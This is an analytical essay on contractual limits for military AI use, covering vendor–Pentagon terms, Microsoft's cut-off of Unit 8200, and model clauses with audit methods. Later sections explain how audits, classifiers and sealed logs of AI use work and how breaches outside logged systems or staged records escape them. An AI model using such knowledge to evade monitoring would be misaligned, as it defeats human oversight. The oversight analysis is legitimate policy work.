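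thezvi's *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk* recounts that Altman told employees the government had agreed not to force the model to do a task it refused. That promise would answer the criticism if it is in the contract. But in his January memo, Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints" on lawful military applications, and those constraints seem to include filters. According to Tillipman, Altman hoped that good models would encourage the government to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted.

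Much depends on the unpublished terms. One of the released documents asks for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the document an early draft and said it had rejected the phrase. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and the document was not marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI may well be right, but at least one government lawyer was unsure which text was in force.

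### Since the amendment

Before the amendment, hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. The Decoder reports that two days after the amendment, OpenAI's national security policy lead, Connie LaRossa, said the terms of the safeguards were "still being negotiated", with three months set aside to settle technical details. OpenAI had already advertised the safeguards as stronger than anyone else's.

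In July Warren asked Hegseth whether OpenAI's wording had changed since February, and which safeguards he had accepted on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI's page shows no amendment after 2 March. In September the company told The Intercept that its signed agreement reflected all three red lines, again omitting the condition about existing rules on human control. No independent audit has become public. Reports of AI use in the war on Iran have mostly concerned Claude, which Central Command reportedly used to help identify targets, so there is little public evidence of how the military uses OpenAI's models on classified networks.

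### The terms of the other vendors

Elon Musk's xAI agreed to "all lawful purposes" shortly before OpenAI did, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). No limits specific to xAI are public. Google agreed to "any lawful government purpose" in April. The Next Web quotes its contract as saying the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". "Should not" is weaker than OpenAI's "shall not", and the last phrase may apply to both uses, which would allow domestic mass surveillance with appropriate oversight. Google's wording is closer to W4 than OpenAI's because it expressly includes target selection. But Tom's Hardware reports that Google must help change its safety settings when the government asks and has no right to veto lawful operational decisions,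 whereas OpenAI says it keeps full control of its filters. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" on classified networks: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which now owns xAI), Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) urged the companies other than OpenAI to publish their full contracts. The Google and xAI papers that The Intercept obtained contain no section on system oversight, but the government had not yet released those companies' contracts for classified networks, which may contain one.

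## Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance and Israel's Unit 8200

The clearest known case of a company enforcing a surveillance ban against a military customer comes from Israel. On 25 September 2025 Microsoft disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services it sold to Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit. Seven weeks earlier, journalists had reported that the unit kept recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform.

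The Guardian investigated the story with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, Unit 8200's own servers could store the calls of only tens of thousands of "suspects". In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and engineers from both sides then built the unit a separate area within Azure that could store the calls of millions. Several sources described the goal as "a million calls an hour", in territories with just over five million inhabitants.

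Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Others said the system had saved Israeli lives by revealing planned attacks. An officer who served in the West Bank said the army searched the recordings for an excuse when it wanted to arrest someone without a good reason. Microsoft replied that Nadella had attended the meeting for only ten minutes, that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, and that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians.

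### The terms Microsoft relied on

On 15 August Microsoft (2025) announced a review of the allegations and wrote that its "standard terms of service prohibit this type of usage". When the company cut the unit off, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2025), told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, "we do not provide technology to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians".

Neither of the two documents containing the terms uses the phrase "mass surveillance". One is the Acceptable Use Policy in Microsoft's *For Online Services*, which applies to every cloud customer. Before the case, the policy had a line about mining cryptocurrency but none about surveillance. It did forbid using a service "in a way prohibited by law" or "to violate the rights of others".

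The other document, Microsoft's code of conduct for AI services, forbids "unlawful tracking, surveillance, stalking, or harassment of a person" in its April 2025 version. It also forbids using personal data for "ongoing surveillance" or "persistent tracking of the individual" without the individual's valid consent. These clauses are more specific, but they apply only to AI services. The code therefore applied if Unit 8200 used Azure's AI to translate calls, but if the unit only stored them, which was the main accusation, Microsoft had to rely on the vaguer policy. Smith did not say which clause the unit had broken.

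The code is also much stricter than the principle Smith announced, because surveillance of one person is enough to break it. Read literally, it forbids police from using Azure's AI to monitor a murder suspect's calls even with a judge's approval, since the suspect has not consented. Microsoft presumably does not cut off every police force that does this. In practice, it seems to act only when the surveillance is "mass", and customers cannot look up the threshold for that.

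Smith referred to "civilians", whatever their nationality, which gives his wording one clear advantage over the limits that Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated with the Pentagon. Those limits protect Americans or people in the United States, so they would not have stopped the Pentagon from recording an entire foreign population.

### Why undefined terms were enough

Microsoft could apply these terms partly because the alleged use, recording most of a population, was far beyond any plausible limit. A reviewer might hesitate over an agency that recorded 5,000 people.

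Microsoft also didn't have to persuade anybody else that a customer had broken its rules. Under the code, customers "deemed by Microsoft" to have broken them may lose access at the company's "sole discretion". The general terms let it restrict an AI service if it has "a reasonable basis to believe" that a customer is violating them. Microsoft describes its dealings with the Israeli defence ministry as a standard commercial relationship, so the ministry had accepted the same terms as any other customer. The Jerusalem Post contrasts this with the Israeli government's cloud contracts with Google and Amazon, which make it difficult for those companies to cancel unilaterally. Under such a contract, a vendor might have needed a definition that would convince a court.

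The same discretion is less reassuring in less extreme cases. In 2026 journalists questioned the growing use of Azure by ICE, the US immigration agency. Microsoft repeated its ban on mass surveillance and said it did "not believe ICE is engaged in such activity" (Endicott, *Microsoft Azure data usage by ICE triples as reports question Microsoft's connection*). Microsoft may think ICE tracks too few people to count as mass surveillance, or it may have seen no records that suggest a breach. Without a definition of mass surveillance, nobody outside the company can check its answer.

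### How the same customer passed one review and failed the next

Microsoft cleared the ministry in May 2025, then cut off part of it in September because it had received better evidence. The wording of the terms did not change between the two decisions.

According to The New Arab, the Associated Press had reported earlier in the year that internal Microsoft data tied several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200. The subscriptions showed that the unit was a customer, but not what it stored.

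Microsoft then conducted an internal review and hired an outside firm to gather more facts. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. In May the company said it had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza, and no evidence that the ministry had broken its terms. It acknowledged it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. The review probably missed the recordings because the reviewers were mainly looking for harm in the war and depended on what employees told them. The limits Microsoft acknowledged do not explain the failure, because the recordings were in its own data centres.

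The August investigation drew on leaked Microsoft documents and intelligence sources. The documents suggested that the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data in the Netherlands by July 2025, and smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. They did not show how much of it belonged to Unit 8200, since dozens of army units bought Azure services. The sources described whose calls the unit recorded and how it used them, but the sources were anonymous and readers could not inspect the recordings.

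The Israeli military first said that it worked with companies under legally supervised agreements, and later denied that Microsoft had ever worked with it on storing or processing data. That denial is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's announcement in May that it supplied Israel's defense ministry with Azure cloud and AI services.

### What business records can prove

Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for the second review, with technical help from a consulting firm. The reviewers examined Microsoft's own records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and chat messages. Nobody opened the ministry's files, because of the company's privacy commitments. The reviewers found evidence that supported "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including information on the ministry's storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services.

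Such records can show who paid for a service, how much of it they used and where, and what employees wrote about the project. They cannot show what is in the files. +972 calculates that 11,500 terabytes is equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. In general, a volume of data *V* holds

*V* / *r*

hours of recordings, where *r* is the amount of data per hour. The calculation assumes about 57.5 megabytes per hour. If the files were drone video at two gigabytes per hour, the same volume would hold fewer than six million hours. An invoice for 11,500 terabytes looks the same in both cases.

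A reviewer can learn more from the records by comparing them with the customer's declared purpose, as chemical weapons inspectors do with a factory's purchases. Microsoft said its work with Unit 8200 concerned cybersecurity. A security project might explain some storage and AI use, but thousands of terabytes of audio would need another explanation. Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms. It has not published the ministry's answer, but it went ahead with the suspension.

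Microsoft could in principle have opened the files, but it had a serious reason for refusing. Hospitals, law firms and governments would hesitate to use a cloud whose owner searched their data whenever a newspaper made an accusation. Refusing left Microsoft with only its records, which would probably not have led it to the recordings. Smith thanked the Guardian because its sources had information that "we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

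The thanks were deserved, but they make Microsoft sound more helpless than it was. In documents from 2023, Microsoft forecast hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue from the partnership over five years, and noted that the unit's leaders hoped to store ten times as much data. One intelligence source said that staff at the Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to be told exactly what the data was, but knew the unit had run out of space for audio files. "You don't have to be a genius to figure it out," the source said. Microsoft therefore had many of the clues before the Guardian published, but no one who put them together had acted.

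### Journalists and employees

Leaked documents and 11 sources, including people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, made the discovery possible. Microsoft employees had also been protesting openly through No Azure for Apartheid, a group some of them founded in 2024. Microsoft cited employees' concerns as one reason for its first review.

Windows Central's *Microsoft moves to block Israeli military from using some Azure cloud* reports that Microsoft fired five employees in connection with the protests. In late August, demonstrators occupied Smith's office, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use* (2026). In July, 60 investors with shares worth $80 million had also asked Microsoft to examine how it monitored customers who misuse its AI.

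No one can say how much the protests influenced the decision to cut off the unit. They had not achieved this before August, when the press published allegations that named the unit, a type of data and a data centre. But reporters might have had less information if nobody inside the company had objected. A surveillance project with fewer participants, or only approving ones, could easily have stayed secret.

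### What stopped and what continued

Microsoft disabled specified subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) reports that the unit lost access to large-scale data processing and AI-powered analysis. Microsoft remained a key supplier to the rest of the military and continued its cybersecurity work. The Jerusalem Post reported that in May 2026 the defence ministry still had licences for Windows and Office and was about to renew its contract.

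This partial sanction follows from the contract. The Acceptable Use Policy allows Microsoft to suspend a service "only to the extent reasonably necessary", and normally requires reasonable notice. This limit protects customers from losing all their services over one department's breach, but it also means that the ministry risked losing only the services involved in the breach.

The data had apparently gone by the time Microsoft cut off access. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* relays the Guardian's account that the unit hastily moved up to 8,000 terabytes out of the Netherlands after the August article. Sources said it might be going to Amazon Web Services, but neither Amazon nor the military answered questions about this. Moving 8,000 terabytes in the 50 days between the article and the cut-off would require an average of about 15 gigabits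 per second, which is feasible for a large data centre.

Lawfare cites military officials who told Israeli newspapers that Unit 8200 had expected Microsoft's decision and backed up its data. A senior defence source also told The Jerusalem Post that operations were unaffected. Officials would have had reason to say this even if the unit had lost useful tools, and Israel Hayom expected a change of cloud provider to take time. But nothing public suggests that the unit had to delete any recordings. Microsoft's terms gave it the power only to stop its own part in the surveillance, and it did so.

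Freezing the files during the review would have preserved the evidence, but locking a government out of its own intelligence data is a much more aggressive step than ending a service. A vendor would need the customer to have already accepted a clause allowing it.

### The findings and changes of 2026

In May 2026 Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, left the company. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* links his departure to an investigation into the subsidiary's work for the defence ministry, and reports that Microsoft placed the subsidiary under its French management. Microsoft's announcement, quoted by The National (2026), said only that he was "stepping down" and praised the subsidiary's growth. According to unnamed sources in Daily Sabah's *Microsoft Israel chief to step down over military surveillance ties*, investigators examined whether local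 employees had fully informed headquarters about the unit's use of Azure. If they had not, that would help explain why the first review, which relied on employee interviews, found nothing.

Also in May, the Electronic Frontier Foundation joined Amnesty International, Access Now and two other groups in asking Microsoft to publish the investigation's findings, according to EFF. The company had promised in August 2025 to share the factual findings. In June it released *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which gives the findings in a few sentences and says they have not changed since September. The summary does not mention the staff departures or settle whether all the data in the Netherlands belonged to Unit 8200, which The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* describes as unclear. Outsiders therefore still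 do not know how many recordings there were, which AI services the unit used or who at Microsoft knew.

The summary lists five areas of change. Microsoft is revising its checks on national security customers before it signs a contract, and will periodically review how its policies apply when a project or a conflict changes. It is giving employees more guidance and has opened a channel for them to report misuse anonymously, as an alternative to leaking documents. But the reports go to Microsoft itself, which found no breach in May 2025, so the channel will be useful only if the company investigates them more thoroughly than it did then.

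The fifth change, which may be the most relevant to this case, concerns security clearances outside the United States. Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF’s use* reports that several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were still reservists. An employee with an Israeli clearance may learn what a project is for and be legally unable to tell headquarters. Microsoft promises clearer guidance, but it cannot release employees from Israeli secrecy law. OpenAI's cleared engineers at the Pentagon could face the same conflict.

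Microsoft's terms now also allow it to use automated classifiers to detect violations on AI services, a clause that Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) dates to 1 May. A classifier might detect that a customer is translating thousands of private calls. But the clause does not cover plain storage, and the April 2025 code refers to customers whom Microsoft has approved for "modified" abuse monitoring. A military customer might well ask for that approval.

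On 15 June Microsoft revised the Acceptable Use Policy "for clarity". In the new text, Microsoft forbids customers to scrape data from its services, reverse engineer them or replicate their functions. The policy still does not mention surveillance.

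## Drafting and auditing two red lines

Microsoft could cut off Unit 8200 without defining mass surveillance because the alleged breach was so extreme. A limit for less obvious cases needs more exact wording. Drafters have tried many approaches, and most left a gap.

| Case | Drafting device | Main loophole | Who checks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon directive | Definitions by function, plus senior review | "Appropriate" judgment has no definition | Officials of the same department | Test results, unpublished reviews |
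| Geneva definition | Capability to identify, select and engage | An old human choice can take a weapon out | Nobody | None required |
| Geneva control measures | "Control and human judgement" | Recommendations without maximums | Each government, for itself | None required |
| Cluster munitions treaty | Weights and numbers | "Assist" has no definition | Other parties and campaigners | The munition, annual reports |
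| Mine Ban Treaty | What sets the mine off | Vehicle mines that people can set off | Other parties, through fact-finding missions | The mine |
| Blinding lasers protocol | Design purpose | Rangefinders aimed at eyes | Nobody | Manufacturers' files |
| Chemical weapons treaty | Purpose of use, with lists | Law enforcement exception | International inspectors | Declarations, accounts, samples |
| US surveillance law | Rules on acquiring data | Purchases and later analysis | A secret court, the Justice Department | Court orders, search logs |
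| EU ban on live face recognition | Conditions and exceptions | Stored video, national security | Courts and regulators | Requests, approvals, logs |
| Anthropic's limits | Two short phrases | No threshold for "mass" or "fully" | The customer | Records that only the government sees |
| OpenAI's contract | References to existing rules | "Intentionally", and policies the customer can rewrite | OpenAI, by its own account | Requests on its servers |
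| Microsoft's terms | A broad ban at the vendor's discretion | No threshold for "mass" | Microsoft | Invoices, emails, leaks |

In many of these cases, the party that the limit binds also holds the evidence, or nobody has to keep any. A better clause therefore has to come with a list of records that must be kept.

The two clauses drafted here are illustrations with no official standing, and the parties would have to negotiate every number in them. They borrow from the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a bill Senator Adam Schiff introduced in the U.S. Senate on 8 June. They also borrow from *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, which a researcher who has since left Google DeepMind drafted as a company policy.

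### Revising "no autonomous weapons"

This sentence doesn't specify whether a weapon counts because of what it can do or because of how its owner intends to use it. Capability is easier to inspect, but a ban on every weapon capable of attacking by itself would outlaw ships' missile defences and many piloted drones. The first revision therefore uses capability to decide which weapons the rule covers, and an event to decide whether someone has broken it.

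> A1. A covered weapon is any combination of weapons, sensors and software that can find or follow an object and apply force to it without a further human command. The armed forces may not attack a target with a covered weapon unless a person has selected that target.

An officer could still "select" every tank of one model in a province, so the second revision requires choosing individual objects, as the ICRC proposed in Geneva.

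> A2. A person selects a target by picking out the particular object, not by naming a type, a description or an area.

A commander who wants to attack a convoy of ten tanks now has to pick out all ten. But even a precise choice can be out of date by the time the weapon strikes. Sari (2026) argues that the duty to verify a target concerns the actual person or object under attack, so nobody can fully fulfill it when activating the weapon. Schiff's Senate bill would require weapons to finish within a "designated timeframe", but a commander could set that timeframe to a week.

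> A3. A selection lapses five minutes after a person last saw the target on a live sensor. The weapon must then break off the attack.

Five minutes is a long time to allow after a weapon loses track of a vehicle. At 50 kilometres an hour, the vehicle could by then be anywhere in an area of about 55 square kilometres.

An officer who approves a program's suggestions within seconds still complies with A1 to A3. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a statutory minimum of five seconds for the human decision, with waivers for commanders and exemptions for urgent defence. But officers reportedly spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's suggestions, so this rule would not have changed how they used it.

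*A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* would have its review body weigh the time per decision, the number of suggestions per reviewer and the quality of the information case by case, with no minimum standard. That may suit a company reviewing a contract, but an officer needs to know the minimum during a shift.

> A4. A named person must select the target after viewing images less than an hour old and, for a building, a dated record of who uses it. If software proposed the target, these duties apply whatever weapon strikes it, and the person must spend at least ten minutes on the decision unless friendly forces are under fire. Anyone who approves more than two of twenty planted errors must stop approving targets until retrained.

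Ten-minute reviews would require few officers. In the war on Iran, the US military struck about 340 targets a day. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take 57 hours a day, the work of about seven officers on eight-hour shifts. The planted errors would expose an officer who opens the file but doesn't read it. The software must cancel each planted target before any weapon receives it.

The words "whatever weapon strikes it" also cover targeting software. Schiff's Senate bill might not, because it exempts systems whose "sole purpose and outcome" is to identify potential targets, and a supplier of targeting software could claim that exemption.

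The last revision adds exceptions and stops anyone from loosening the clause by rewriting a policy it refers to.

> A5. A1 to A4 do not apply to mines, or to weapons that fire at incoming munitions or uncrewed aircraft while an operator can stop the weapons. Only a published amendment, not a directive, policy or legal opinion, can change these words and numbers.

Exceptions need as much care as prohibitions. Schiff's Senate bill has an exception for situations that leave no time for human approval, provided that death or serious injury is not a foreseeable result. The exception lists systems for defence against incoming munitions, and then "unmanned aircraft systems". As printed, it covers drones themselves, though the drafters presumably meant defence against drones.

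### What the weapons clause permits

W1, the ship's gun, may fire at missiles without a selection, but may fire at a crewed boat only after somebody has selected that boat. Launching W2, the Harpy, to search for any radar breaks the clause. W3 may pursue the vehicle its pilot clicked on, for up to five minutes after the pilot last saw it, but may not search for another. W4 may continue to propose targets, but approving one after 20 seconds is a breach unless friendly forces are under fire.

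Reviewers could disagree about when that exception applies, because in a large war somebody is always under fire. They could also disagree about where a network of sensors ends and the covered weapon begins. The clause leaves it to the law of armed conflict to determine whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive.

The clause would prevent some legitimate attacks. The biggest loss would be the Harpy's normal use, because air defence crews switch their radars on briefly and move them, and many of these radars are far from civilians. A drafter who found this too restrictive could exempt attacks on military radars inside a mapped area for, say, 30 minutes. A mobile rocket launcher found by software would also escape if it stopped for only six minutes, unless friendly forces were under fire. Armies would have to keep records for ordinary heat-seeking missiles too, because these can follow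 an object without further commands.

### Revising "no mass surveillance"

A numerical threshold for "mass" would encourage agencies to stay just below it. Senator Slotkin's bill avoids this by requiring a legal basis for each person. But an agency could still use circular reasoning, citing a model's flag that somebody is suspicious as its basis. *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* prevents this by requiring facts from sources independent of the AI's output, as does the first revision.

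> B1. A police, military or intelligence agency, or a company working for one, may use software to produce a personal result about someone only if a judge has approved a record of facts that show why the agency needs to investigate or protect that particular person. The facts must not come from the software. In an emergency, the agency may apply for approval up to 48 hours afterwards. A personal result is any output that names, locates, profiles, scores or ranks a person or a person's device.

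An agency might argue that it bought the data rather than collected it. The framework for government AI contracts defines acquisition as any process that brings data about people into a system where the AI processes it, whatever the agency calls that process. Schiff's Senate bill would also bar the Pentagon from buying data that another government body obtained by means the bill would forbid the Pentagon to use.

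> B2. B1 applies to all data, whether the agency intercepted, recorded, bought or scraped it, or received it from someone else. B1 does not apply when an official looks up one named person in an official register.

Without the second sentence, a police officer would need a judge to check a driving licence.

The EU's ban on live face recognition does not cover stored video, which falls under weaker rules. The third revision removes that distinction, but it also has to deal with suspects whose names the police do not know.

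> B3. B1 applies to every search, however old the data. The agency needs a judge's order to look for an unknown person, and the order must specify the place, the hours and the maximum number of people the software may return.

The next loophole is the word "intentionally" in OpenAI's contract. Schiff's Senate bill closes it by forbidding certain uses of AI if surveillance is their "intent, purpose, or outcome", but this is harsh on someone whose translation program unexpectedly ranks a citizen as a suspect. The fourth revision therefore separates intended surveillance from unexpected outcomes.

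> B4. The agency's purpose is no defence. If the software produces a personal result that B1 to B3 do not allow, the agency must seal and log the result, and delete it within 30 days unless a judge approves its use. Sealing a result excuses the agency only if a competent operator would not have expected that result.

Finally, the clause must specify whom it protects and who can redefine its terms. Tech Policy Press' *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?* argues that limiting only domestic surveillance makes the rest of the world a legitimate target. The framework for government AI contracts protects everyone from untargeted profiling but requires a judge only for US citizens, permanent residents and people on US soil.

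> B5. B1 to B4 protect everyone. For foreigners abroad, a senior official may approve in place of a judge. Definitions in other laws, manuals and legal opinions do not apply, and only a published amendment can change these words.

| Use | Permitted | Breach | Still a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1: profiles from purchased phone locations | One suspect's movements, with approval; counts of phones in an area | Profiles of a whole city | Whether a count is so small that it identifies somebody |
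| S2: face search over stored video | One suspect, with approval; an unknown attacker, within a judge's order | Identifying everyone at a protest | How many streets and hours a judge should allow |
| S3: sorting intercepts that contain citizens' calls | Ranking the calls of approved foreign targets | Ranking every call on a cable | Whether a summary without a name still identifies the citizen |

In S2 the software still compares the suspect's face with everyone else's. The clause allows this if the comparison produces no result about the other people, which some privacy advocates will consider too lenient.

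The clause's main drawback for intelligence agencies would be that they could no longer discover suspects by ranking all the traffic on a cable. They would also have more paperwork. If the record for each foreign target took an hour, the roughly 350,000 targets that American agencies had under Section 702 in 2025 would take about 175 people working full-time for a year, though the agencies already document their targets.

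The clause also does not cover storage by itself. An agency could record and keep a whole population's calls, as Unit 8200 reportedly did, and would break the clause only when software produced results about people. A cloud company that wanted to prevent the storage would need another sentence, such as one capping the number of people whose calls a customer may keep without an individual basis.

### The records and the inspectors

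| Question | Weapons clause | Surveillance clause |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved it? | The person who selected the target | The judge or official, and the analyst who applied |
| What did they see? | The images, the building record and the software's suggestion | The written facts and their sources |
| How long did they take? | Time from opening the file to deciding | Times of application, approval and search |
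| How often did they refuse? | Refusals and planted errors caught, per person | Refusals, per judge or official |
| How much did the software cover? | Targets proposed, and area and minutes searched | People compared and people returned |
| On what basis? | The order, and the last live view of the target | The legal basis for each person or search |
| Which software ran? | Version, settings and every change to them | Version, instructions and data sources |

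Most auditors cannot enter a classified system, but the inspectors general of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies can. They hold clearances and can demand documents, but the president can dismiss them, as President Trump did with the Pentagon's in January 2025. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, is better protected from the president. It can publish what it finds but cannot order anyone to stop it. In October 2026 it reported that Pentagon officials say their AI projects don't always closely follow the department's guidelines, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

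A contract could also give access to a private auditor with cleared staff. The framework for government AI contracts calls for a neutral auditor that both sides accept. It also sets up a seven-member company review body in which only two or three members hold top-secret clearances, so that secrecy rules don't bind the majority. The company's leaders can override this body, but its AI employees see the number of overrides in a yearly report, which is a fairly mild deterrent.

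The Pentagon would probably resist any of this in a contract. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, write that the Pentagon's deals after the break with Anthropic appear to give it more control over how it uses the models. They also cite reports that the military has struggled to remove Claude from important systems, which suggests a supplier that is hard to replace has some bargaining power.

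Courts are better placed to enforce the surveillance clause than the weapons clause. The FISA court already handles secret files and could compare the approvals with the search logs. No American court routinely reviews targeting, and judges would see the file long after the strike. In one workable arrangement, inspectors general would draw a random sample every month, an outside auditor with a security clearance would repeat a tenth of their checks, and the FISA court would settle disputes about surveillance.

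### What a sample can find

Suppose a share *p* of the logged sessions breaks a clause, where a session is one decision on a target or one search for people. If an auditor examines *k* sessions at random, the chance of finding at least one breach is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

| Share of sessions in breach | Sessions needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
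| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

The number of sessions auditors need to check is roughly three divided by the breach rate. For large systems, it hardly depends on the total number of sessions. At 20 minutes per session, the 2,995 checks would take about 1,000 hours, or one week for 25 auditors. The formula assumes auditors recognise every breach they look at. If they recognise only half, they need to check about twice as many sessions.

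A random sample will probably miss a rare but enormous breach. If one search in a million profiled an entire city, a sample of 2,995 would have a 0.3% chance of including it. Auditors should also examine every search that returned more than, say, 1,000 people, and the work of every officer who never refuses.

Software can check every session, but false alarms would far outnumber real ones, as with OpenAI's filters. Given a million lawful requests and 100 forbidden ones, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of the lawful requests and catches 90% of the forbidden ones would raise 10,000 false alarms and 90 real ones. Passing these alarms to a second classifier of the same quality would leave 100 false alarms and 81 real ones if the two made mistakes independently. Classifiers trained on similar data often make the same mistakes, so the actual improvement would be smaller.

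Sampling the log cannot find a breach that happens outside the logged system. If an analyst copies the phone locations to another computer and profiles the city there, *p* is zero in the log, and the formula gives zero for every *k*. To find such a breach, auditors have to compare the log with evidence that its keepers do not control. They can check data brokers' invoices against the logged searches, or the number of missiles missing from a depot against the logged attacks.

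The battlefield also provides evidence. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, suggests examining wreckage and looking for reactions too fast for a human or swarms too large for the available operators. A drone with no means of receiving commands probably chose its target alone, although drones following pre-programmed routes can look like an autonomous swarm.

### Sealed records and newer methods

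Records are convincing only if nobody could have altered them. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed a way to seal them. They considered it virtually impossible to prove in advance that a drone has no autonomous mode, because an army can switch one on or install it after the inspectors leave. Their scheme checks attacks afterwards instead:

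1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls and the commands, along with the identities of the operator and the commander.
2. A device computes a hash of this record, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes a single bit. The authors call the device a "glass box" because its design is public.
3. The glass box stores the hash with the time of the command and sends both to a second box on the weapon, which separately logs when it fired. The command has to come first.
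4. Inspectors regularly collect the hashes, which reveal nothing about the operation.
5. If they later doubt an attack, they request the original record and check that it still produces the same hash.

In *Verification Is Possible*, an update, Altmann (2024) suggests that inspectors choose attacks at random or after a complaint, and wait some months until the information no longer matters to the fighting. A weapon that destroys itself would send its data to the control station before impact. He acknowledges that researchers still have to study ways of cheating.

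A hash proves that nobody changed the record after sealing it, but a staged recording would pass the same test. The console also sends its code to the weapon just after the attack, when jamming may have cut the link to a drone like W3. Under the weapons clause, the console could instead send the code when the pilot selects the target.

More recent research applies similar ideas to AI models in data centres. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a device that hashes all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre. An auditor can later pick hashes at random and have a secure facility check the data behind them, so the auditor never reads the data directly. They calculate that 3,200 such checks would have a 96% chance of exposing misreporting if it affected 0.1% of records. The design doesn't cover undeclared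 computers, so it only partly solves the problem of unlogged systems.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes narrowing it further by having chips issue receipts for their work. The receipts would have to add up to the data centre's full capacity, so an operator could not hide a large job on declared machines. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that similar devices might one day enforce rules inside drones, but nobody has shown that this works.

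*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) runs a model inside a protected part of the processor, which records every action the model takes and whether the action followed the rules. Several regulators can verify the record without seeing the model. The system is meant for tests before release, but a similar record would also suit the surveillance clause because it could show which databases a model had opened.

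Other tools help a company see how customers use its models without reading their conversations. *Clio* (2024) describes an Anthropic system that uses AI to summarise patterns across a million conversations and can reveal coordinated abuse. *CanaryBench* (2026) tests whether such summaries leak private details. A summary could show an auditor that one account mostly builds profiles of people, but the auditor would still have to look up the legal basis for each profile.

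Companies need auditing too, since some of the evidence is on their servers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance and recommends that governments require audits when they buy AI for defence. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. The paper also argues that an audit's conclusions should expire when the system changes, which matters if a supplier updates its model every few weeks.

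All these methods work best when the organisation under inspection cooperates. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules on the use of AI models. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but none was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The Pentagon would be such an operator on its own closed network. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with nuclear treaties, under which inspectors could tell missile types apart by measuring neutrons. For now, an audit of military AI depends on a law or contract that compels the military to keep the records and let somebody see them.

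### Do precise clauses teach evasion?

A precise clause shows people where its edges are. An agency might have software print addresses instead of names and argue that an address is not a person. An army might have one program rank neighbourhoods and another rank buildings, then deny that either proposed a target. A general clause behind the specific ones would deal with both:

> C1. Nobody may arrange software, data, staff or contracts to obtain a result that A1 to A5 or B1 to B5 forbid.

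Schiff's Senate bill also combines a list of prohibitions with a general one, which covers any use of AI that poses "an unacceptable level of risk" to safety or civil liberty. An officer could hardly apply those words. C1 is narrower because the specific clauses already define the forbidden results, but people will still disagree about what counts as an arrangement. They need somebody to ask:

> C2. Anyone unsure whether these clauses allow a use may ask a standing panel, which must answer within ten working days. The panel publishes its answer without operational details, and the answer binds later cases. In an emergency, a commander may act first but must report to the panel within 24 hours.

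It would be unfair to punish people under C1 for something they could not have known was wrong. The panel could order them to stop at once, and penalize only those who continue or who hid the arrangement. Its published answers would gradually settle what the remaining vague words mean.

The panel could start by ruling on invented cases, before any real dispute arises. The UN's disarmament research institute published a compendium of scenarios involving autonomous weapons in June 2026, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR)*. If two groups of reviewers worked through such scenarios separately, the cases they disagreed on would show the drafters which words to revise next.
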